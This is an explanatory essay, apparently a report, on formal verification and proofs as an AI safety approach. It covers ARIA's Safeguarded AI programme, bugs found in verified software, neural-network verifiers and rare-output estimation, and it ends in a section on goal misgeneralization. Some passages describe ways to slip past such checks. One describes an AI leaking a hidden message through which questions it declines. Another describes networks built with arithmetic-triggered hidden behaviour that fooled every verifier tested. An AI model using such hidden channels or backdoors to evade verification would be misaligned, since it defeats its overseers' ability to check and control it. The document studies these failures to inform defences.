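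DNA synthesis was one of the paper's proposed applications. Dickson doubts that anyone will build a provably safe synthesis machine, because predicting whether a virus would harm people would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann suggests proving only that none of a virus's proteins can get it through the outer membrane of a human cell, since such a virus cannot infect a person. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she acknowledges that the wider defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. She is right that a narrow condition can replace a vast simulation, but the proof then covers fewer kinds of harm. For example, a virus that destroyed wheat crops could pass the test and cause a famine.

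Dickson and Ammann disagree less about chatbots. Dickson doesn't expect a proof that a chatbot will never misinform anyone, and Ammann agrees that natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She sees better prospects for the approach in electrical grids, supply chains and critical software. She also limits it to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This excludes one of the situations that first made people want proofs, where an AI knows more about the world than its designers do.

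An AI could also hide dangerous messages in outputs that pass verification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Over 1,000 questions, it could still convey a short message by choosing which ones to decline. Many tasks also have more than one acceptable answer, and for those she suggests limiting how much information the choice of answer can carry.

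Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, and accepts that the buyer must then trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. That assumption is narrower than trusting the whole machine, and specialists can test it.

Ammann and the original paper both point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. An explicit model at least lets other people examine those beliefs. This is the best argument for the approach, and Dickson's critique does not undermine it.

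Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. That doesn't follow, because an AI's own model may be accurate but impossible for people to read. Causing harm can also take less knowledge than preventing it, since prevention requires anticipating every way the harm could happen.

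### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing with £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

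In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million phase that would have trained specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have selected none of the applicants. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

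ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Ammann has succeeded him as director.

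In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware designs and models. It is due to finish at the end of 2027, but ARIA's *Funded projects* already lists Kosoy's project on learning theory as closed. An Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents "in the world" is still active.

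ARIA's reasons for these changes concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the changes are not evidence that modelling physical systems is infeasible, but the programme will now produce less evidence on that question. The first round of physical projects is continuing. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

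Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, where he saw many of the greatest difficulties. Ammann's plan is partly consistent with that prediction. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. Software is a sensible place to start because a proof about a program can often cover every possible input, whereas nobody can list everything the customers of an electrical grid might do.

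## The record of formally verified software

For some ordinary programs, which are much simpler than AI agents, a computer has checked every step of a proof of correctness. If such a program fails, the cause is probably something the proof assumed or left out, because the checker is unlikely to have accepted a faulty step. These failures therefore show the limits of what proofs can guarantee.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

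A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several computers so that it can carry on if one crashes. The computers must agree on what happened in what order, even though messages between them may arrive late or not at all. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each proof had the form "if A, then G", where the assumptions A covered the network, the disk, the operating system and the proof tools.

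The team read the code and documentation, guessed which assumptions might be false, and tried to break them. Their main tool was a fuzzer, a program that interferes with what a server receives from its surroundings. It reproduced faults that sometimes occur in real networks and operating systems, such as duplicate packets, incomplete disk writes and unexpected errors. The team also checked each system for bugs they had found in the other two, and for bugs that other researchers had found in unverified systems.

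"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, Verdi, Chapar and IronFleet. None were in the protocols, although the search lasted more than eight months and included looking for protocol bugs. The study also examined known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found many protocol errors, even in mature systems. Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, or in the libraries and runtime beneath it. Verdi had eight of these and Chapar had three. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none of these. Of the other five bugs, two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools.

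Five of the shim-layer bugs involved communication. Chapar's servers sent each other updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, but the algorithm required a reliable network. In the team's test, one client sets an entry to "NA" and then changes it to "Request", and a second client reads the request and posts a reply. A duplicate of the "NA" packet then arrives, and the server applies it, overwriting the request. A third client now sees the reply but not the request, even though Chapar's developers had set out to prove that no client would ever see an effect without its cause.

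Three more bugs involved the disk. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely stored, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. When Verdi restarted and couldn't open the snapshot for any reason, it assumed that none existed. A temporary error, such as having too many files open, could make it silently ignore the saved data and return wrong answers.

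The last three appeared when a server had been offline and needed to catch up. Missing about 200 requests caused one crash, missing about 2,500 caused another failure, and missing more than 500,000 caused a third. At 100 requests per second, a server would miss that many in 2 seconds, 25 seconds and 83 minutes. The third failure occurred in a function that the proof software had generated from the verified program. The function returned the right list of missing requests, but it called itself once for each of them, and the proof did not account for the memory this used.

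IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once, though many users would expect this. The server did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the altered server still passed verification. If a bank ran the altered server and a customer's computer resent "deposit $100" after a lost reply, the account might receive $200. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property.

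The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. A check repeated the condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail. Two of the three bugs in the verification tools could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It tests the unverified code around the proof and deliberately breaks the verified code to check whether the verifier rejects it. If the verifier accepts the broken version, the specification may be incomplete. This check is useful for any specification, since reading one rarely reveals what is missing.

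### Verified code under heavy testing

Tests of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, show a similar pattern. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in C. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

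One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. At the time, the proof did not cover the front end, which reads the C code and works out what type of number each expression is. Csmith found six bugs there that produced wrong code. One program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, which is always true. CompCert treated both as numbers without a sign, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295, so the comparison came out false. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

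Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so it can't hold anything below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so the instruction counted as correct in the proof. The next program in the chain rejected it.

Testers spent about six processor-years looking for wrong code from the verified middle part of CompCert and found none. The same method found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested, so the result is strong evidence for the proof.

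Verified code in everyday use has a similar record. Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, a cryptographic software company, helped to build HACL*, a library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the project has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified code that help it run on different machines. In nine years, the project has twice found mistakes in its specifications. More often, users have found bugs in the unverified lines, such as those that handle the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number. These bugs appeared on types of machine that the project did not test.

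Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, is only partly verified. One recent bug was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. Another was in code Bhargavan had written to substitute for a processor instruction, and the computers he tested on never ran that code. So far, nobody has found a bug in the verified parts.

People can easily mistake a proof about one component for a proof about the whole program. The blog kirancodes.me describes tests of a compression program written and partly verified in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The proofs cover compressing and decompressing data, but not the code that reads a ZIP archive's headers. A 156-byte ZIP file can crash the program if its header lists a size of several exabytes for the contents, because the program tries to reserve that much memory. An ordinary unzip program first checks the header against the size of the file. The tests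 also found a buffer overflow in the runtime software that Lean programs rely on.

### seL4 and Spectre

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. The best-known verified kernel is seL4. Its 8,700 lines of C required 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). When seL4's developers announced the proof in 2009, they said they had assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct, that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly, and that the hardware worked as described.

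Later work removed the compiler from this list for some processors by checking the compiled kernel itself. The developers also proved that a suitably configured seL4 prevents information from passing between programs that it should keep apart. This proof does not cover timing leaks, where one program learns something from how long an operation takes.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws that affected most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. Suppose the discarded instructions read a secret number, 7, and then fetched item 7 from a table. An attacker who measures how long each item takes to load will find that item 7 loads fastest, and so learn the secret without permission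 to read it.

Spectre did not make any of seL4's theorems false, because it exploits how long instructions take and the theorems concern what instructions compute. The developers had openly excluded timing leaks, so a careful reader of their assumptions would have known that the proof gave no protection against them, but would probably not have guessed how much an attacker could learn from them.

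Ammann excluded AI systems that can exploit new physics, but Spectre shows that an attacker can get around a proof without new physics. Spectre exploits behaviour that engineers had built into chips sold for years, but that the usual models of those chips left out.

Verified cryptographic code can still be vulnerable to timing attacks, which infer a secret key from how long the code takes to run. Programmers try to write code whose running time doesn't depend on the key, but a compiler may undo this when it optimizes the program for speed. Bhargavan states that Cryspen has not proved that the compiled libcrux resists timing attacks, and asks anyone for whom they are a serious threat to talk to the company before using the library. This disclosure lets customers decide whether the proof covers the threats they face, though the weakness remains.

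### Bringing the hardware into the proof

Another response is to include more of the machine in the theorem. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small kernel used to teach operating systems. Their model describes a computer with eight processor cores, interrupts, a disk that writes directly to memory, and power failures at any moment. For the cores, they used the official formal description of the RISC-V processor design. Their theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

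The two researchers planned the proof, and AI agents helped them write it. The work took 102 days, including building the framework. The proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of kernel code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. Because a program checks the proof, people only have to read the theorem and the model.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed the system. It also uncovered a bug in the official processor description, which the proof assumed was correct. A proof checker cannot compare such a description with a real chip, so if an error in the description had made a faulty kernel look safe, the checker would have accepted the proof.

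The main theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world" and no crash or other error occurs, the only possible output is "hello world". The theorem also lists the error messages that may appear instead. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that a computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, but that running the system shows it does print. They have not proved that programs keep making progress, which is part of what makes an operating system useful.

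The theorem doesn't rule out one program obtaining another's data through a leak like Spectre. If a user types a command that overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer limits what appears on the screen, although the kernel stays intact. The proof also assumes certain rules about the order in which each core's changes to memory become visible to the other cores. The RISC-V standard permits chips with looser rules, and the theorem doesn't cover those chips.

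Most desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V ones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published machine-checked proof covering the whole run of a common type of Linux program on an x86 processor. They work from the compiled program, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted and the same method can cover many programming languages.

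### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, most software was too expensive to verify formally. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove that tests of 123 open-source libraries could not crash under stated conditions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they turned existing fuzz tests into proofs. Fuzz tests feed a library many automatically generated inputs and check for crashes, but even a very long test tries only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The proofs cover every input below 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

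The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs amount to about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. While trying to construct them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

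EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions on the guarantees:

- They apply to 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries, and not to every way of using a library.
- The input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The program must run on RISC-V and Linux as the proofs model them.
- The property proved is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

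The third condition matters to most users because their computers and phones have other kinds of processor, so they run different compiled versions of the same libraries. These users benefit from the bug fixes, but the theorems do not cover the programs on their machines.

The fourth condition describes a fairly weak output guarantee. An image library that turned every photograph black could satisfy it, as long as no assertion in the test checked the picture. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format, which is a stronger guarantee. That proof was possible because the standard already existed, but most programs have nothing comparable to check against.

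In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue, like Ammann, that making proofs easier to produce shifts the difficulty to specifications and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that this work still takes skill, but IronFleet's missing requirement and the error in the RISC-V description support their argument. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been verified, because people use "verified" to mean many different things.

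In a review of a verified virtual machine, the Ethereum Foundation notes that proving even a weak statement with extra assumptions helps security specialists, because they can concentrate on what the proof doesn't cover. This only works if the proof comes with a statement of its limits as precise as Cryspen's.

### From where failures occur to how often

The bug counts don't measure how often verified software fails. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. They also acknowledge that nobody can know how many bugs such a search misses. Nor does finding a bug show how often it causes harm. Verdi's crash after 500,000 missed requests might never happen on a reliable network but happen every week on a poor one.

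Even the absence of protocol bugs is weak evidence about verified systems in general, because only three were examined. If 63% of all such systems had a protocol bug, even a search that caught every one would find none in three randomly chosen systems about one time in 20. The six processor-years of testing on CompCert are much stronger evidence about CompCert, but they cover only one compiler, tested on random programs.

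Developers also choose what to verify. Compilers, encryption routines and protocols have fairly clear definitions of correct behaviour, which makes them good candidates for proof. If proofs work best for this kind of software, the record of verified software will look better than it would if developers verified everything.

An AI agent that runs a hospital ward would be a much harder case. The interface code where Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs was typically a few hundred lines long, and they could test it because they knew what a network may do to a packet. The 1980 UDP standard allows packets to be lost or duplicated, yet Chapar's developers still relied on a network that wouldn't lose or duplicate them. Nobody has written a standard for what patients, nurses and visitors may do, and no fuzzer can test all of it before the agent starts work.

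## Proofs about trained neural networks

Most of an AI agent's behaviour comes from a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well on many examples. The weights are the internal property that matters most for current AI. A developer can read every one of them, and can therefore prove things about what the network will compute, at least if the network is small.

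### Bounding a network's outputs

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant. A common type, the ReLU, passes on this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network with two such neurons sets the dose of a painkiller from a pain score x between 0 and 4:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 2)

dose = h₁ − h₂

Its makers want to prove that the dose never exceeds 3 units. Testing can't cover every score, because there are infinitely many between 0 and 4. A verifier can instead pass the whole interval through the network, one layer at a time. If x lies between 0 and 4, then h₁ lies between 0 and 4 and h₂ between 0 and 2. The dose is therefore at least 0 − 2 = −2 and at most 4 − 0 = 4.

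These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The dose could reach 4 only if h₁ were 4 while h₂ was 0. But h₁ is 4 only when x is 4, and then h₂ is 2. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same x.

A better verifier keeps the formulas and splits the range of x at the point where a neuron switches on. For x up to 2, h₂ is zero, so the dose equals x and is at most 2. For x from 2 to 4, the dose is x − (x − 2), which is always 2. So the dose never exceeds 2, which proves the claim. If the makers had claimed that the dose never exceeds 1, the verifier could have refuted that claim with a counterexample such as x = 1.5.

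Splitting on every neuron soon becomes impossible. A network with 300 neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most splits because many neurons stay on, or stay off, over the whole range of inputs, but the general problem is NP-hard.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Five inputs describe the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. One property to be proved is that, over a certain range of distances and speeds, a network never gives the advisory "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, describes a verifier that could handle these networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier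 methods could analyse.

Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished. Verifiers have improved greatly since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

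The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. These figures measure the verifiers and don't show how safe neural networks usually are, since the people who set the questions often left out easy ones and included some properties they knew to be false. The table gives the winner's results on some of the tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs covered by each question | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
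|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | A region of positions and speeds | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | A box around known paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to one picture | 123 | 0 | 77 |
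| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Changes to one picture | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Objects seen by a robot's camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs, VGGNet16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property of the largest network but only 62% of the properties of the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and their calculations are harder to bound than those of ReLU networks. Another tool reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. But Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, and the same tool received ten penalties elsewhere for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

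The tool in fourth place received 94 such penalties, so a verifier's result is weaker evidence than a proof that a separate program has checked. The organisers hope to eventually require checkable proofs. The tool in second place, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, received no penalties.

Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One of the competition's classifiers labels 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. A verifier can prove for 66% of the photographs that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, labels 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

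### Which inputs the proofs cover

Most of these theorems guarantee a property of the network's output for every input in a set. For ACAS Xu, the set is a range of positions and speeds, which is close to what pilots care about. The theorem holds whatever the other aircraft does next, but it covers only the network's advice. Preventing a collision also requires accurate sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice, and advice that works.

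Pictures are harder, because nobody can write a formula for "contains a stop sign". Researchers take a picture that a person has labelled and prove that the network gives the same label to every picture within a small distance of it. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value may change by one step out of 255. This is useful against an opponent who makes invisible changes to a picture. But if a cloud darkens the scene by 10%, a value of 200 falls by 20 steps, and snow on the sign or a different viewing angle can change the values much more. A million such proofs would cover a million pictures and their near-copies, which would almost certainly not include the next picture a car's camera takes.

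The benchmark with the robot's camera describes a physical change instead, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so a robot rolling across a room would immediately leave that range.

Sentences raise a similar problem. In the competition, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network classifies the list. The proof covers the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and some of its paraphrases. Parts of the box may correspond to no sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody thought of may fall outside it. The proof also applies only to the tiny network, not to the language model, which does most of the processing.

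One benchmark uses a second network to generate pictures of a car at a chosen distance, with four more numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then cover a range of meaningfully different scenes. This describes the world better than allowing only small changes to a given picture, but it includes only scenes the generator can produce. The generator is itself a trained world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues placed trained simulators that nobody can inspect near the bottom of their ranking of world models.

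The drone benchmark comes closest to an outcome guarantee, because its theorem is about whether the drone's flight is stable. The equations of motion come from another small network, trained to approximate how such a drone moves. The environment class therefore contains only drones that move as that network predicts, and a gust of wind could make a real drone move differently.

### Arithmetic in the deployed system

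Proofs about a network usually treat its calculations as exact, but computers round their results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show how much rounding can matter. The usual 64-bit number format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so a computer that rounds it down to 2⁵³ gets 0 when it adds 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in that order. If it adds 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ first, it gets the correct answer, 1. Chips that perform many additions in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time.

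The effect is usually tiny, but an attacker who supplies a network can make it large. For example, the network could contain this sum and give normal answers when the result is 1 and the opposite answers when it is 0. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would approve it. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by the order or precision of the arithmetic, and misled every verifier they tested. The trigger depends on how the machine does arithmetic, so testing on a machine without the trigger would not reveal the problem.

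The same weights can therefore be safe on one machine and harmful on another. Engineers can reduce the problem with fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error. They could also include the exact machine in the theorem, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for their kernel, but this would be much harder for a large network on parallel chips.

### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

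The methods described so far bound a network's outputs without using an explanation of how it solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first worked out the algorithm their network had learned, then used it to prove a result about all inputs.

Their network is a one-layer transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. From the dimensions they give, it has 8,320 parameters. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points, which on average were right on 99.92% of all sequences. Because there are only about 16.8 million possible sequences, a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Each additional number in the input multiplies the number of sequences by 64.

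The network uses a simple method, attending about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one and then copying what it attends to. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on related sequences with four. Checking only the simpler sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of about 95%.

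They tried 102 proof strategies. The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out. With about 2²¹ operations, the best result in their main comparison was a guaranteed accuracy of 70%. Some strategies guaranteed only 0.0003%, which is below the 1.6% expected from random guessing. The approximation errors were small, but the proofs had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way.

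These guarantees also depend on a distribution of inputs, here one in which every sequence is equally likely. The network copies a number reliably only if that number is above about 6, and one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of smaller numbers. If users entered only such sequences, the network could be wrong every time without contradicting the 95% guarantee.

Researchers have since written similar proofs for networks that learned modular addition and other group operations, but each network and task needed a new proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate this in principle with a crosscoder, a second network that describes activity across many layers using a short list of features. The error bound at each layer is the previous bound times a constant, plus a new error. If the constant is 2, an error of 0.001 adds about 4 to the bound 12 layers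 later, even if the real errors mostly cancel. In tests on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for single layers but none for the whole model.

Descriptions in terms of features can also be unreliable when the input changes slightly. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined networks that stand in for parts of GPT-2, an early language model, to show which of its features are active. Retraining one of these stand-ins cut its proven maximum error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed active across a set that included paraphrases of the original sentence. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases.

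### The gap in size

Ladner and Althoff analysed GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attempted to analyse the whole of GPT-2's smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. They allowed small changes to the numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word). These changes were only 3 to 7% as large as the smallest change that would turn one token into another, so the inputs they considered included no text other than the original.

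The result for the whole model also relies on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, so it is strong evidence but not a strict proof. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. The method took about 45 minutes per sample on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters.

Developers seldom publish the sizes of the leading models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. The proofs about VGGNet16 cover only variations on particular pictures, so the network of Gross and colleagues is a better comparison for a guarantee over all inputs. Kimi K2 is about 120 million times larger than that network.

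Faster verifiers could narrow this gap, but they would still need a set of inputs and a property to prove. A theorem could cover all possible texts without listing them, just as the proofs about the painkiller dose covered an infinite range of scores. However, someone would first have to define what counts as a harmful answer to each text.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has also looked for alternatives to proof. One idea is to assume that unexplained errors are independent, instead of assuming that they combine in the worst way. For example, if 100 errors each add or subtract 0.01, the worst total is 1, but independent errors typically add up to about 0.1. The smaller figure is more useful if the errors are independent, but it could be badly wrong if an attacker has arranged them.

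Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate how likely small transformers are to produce outputs too rare to find by random sampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives its possible outputs, and extends it to rare cases. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for having oversampled those inputs. Importance sampling did better, and both beat random sampling.

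Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in ten requests that contain a certain phrase, and to no others. If the phrase occurs in one request in 100,000, the overall chance of a dangerous answer is one in a million. Finding one by random sampling would take about a million requests. With importance sampling, a tester can try only requests that contain the phrase, find a failure rate of 10%, and divide it by 100,000. But if the search misses a second dangerous phrase, the estimate will be too low.

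The estimate also depends on how often people use the phrase. If a news story makes the phrase a thousand times more common, the chance of a dangerous answer rises to one in a thousand, even though the model has not changed. An opponent who always includes the phrase will succeed one time in ten. Wu and Hilton require a formally specified distribution of inputs, and choosing one for a deployed model means predicting what people will ask it. They see low-probability estimation as a way to improve a model's worst-case behaviour, because developers could train the model to reduce the estimated chance of a bad output before anyone finds an input that causes one.

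Later work has addressed smaller probabilities and more capable systems. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For instance, if each of six steps has a one in ten chance once the previous one has occurred, the whole event has a one in a million chance. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates, because underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates can waste an auditor's time.

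*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) fixes the input and estimates how often an agentic model's own random choices lead to a given event, so it needs no distribution of inputs. This suits a developer who wants to know the risk of running one task many times. To estimate the risk across all the tasks an agent will receive, the developer would still need to know how often each one occurs.

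## Tests and incidents in unfamiliar situations

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will do, so developers rely mostly on tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, examines leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended. Tests support a claim about an agent's future behaviour only on the assumption that it will meet situations similar to those it was tested in.

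### A coin in a new place

In the video game CoinRun, a player starts at the left end of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it, rewarding the agent only for reaching the coin. The coin was at the right end of every training level, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but uses them for something its designers didn't want.

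A success rate can hide this problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained in this way got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels. This doesn't show that the agent was looking for the coin even some of the time, because a baseline agent got it in 55.5% of levels. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, and it didn't turn back when it missed the coin.

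A version of the argument about n actions explains why training could not have prevented this. Two teams of designers could use the same levels, with the coin always at the right end, even if one team wanted an agent that collects coins and the other wanted an agent that reaches the end. Both teams would give the same rewards in every level, so training would produce the same agent. Once the coin moves, that agent fails the first team if it runs past the coin and the second if it stops there. More training on the same levels would not help, because although the agent could see where the coin was, the rewards contained no information about which goal the designers had in mind.

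More varied levels can supply that information. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level also went for coins elsewhere in the level. This is encouraging because the agent did well in situations outside its training, which none of the theorems predicts. But these researchers knew which feature to vary. Designers who don't know what an agent will encounter can't easily tell which of the many constant features of its training it has come to depend on.

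In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. This goal misgeneralization was mild, since it only wasted time.

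The researchers also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of cases. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so nobody could have predicted this from the rewards alone. In principle, the preference could be found in the agent's weights, but methods for proving properties of weights still need someone to specify which property to check.

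### A superhuman Go program

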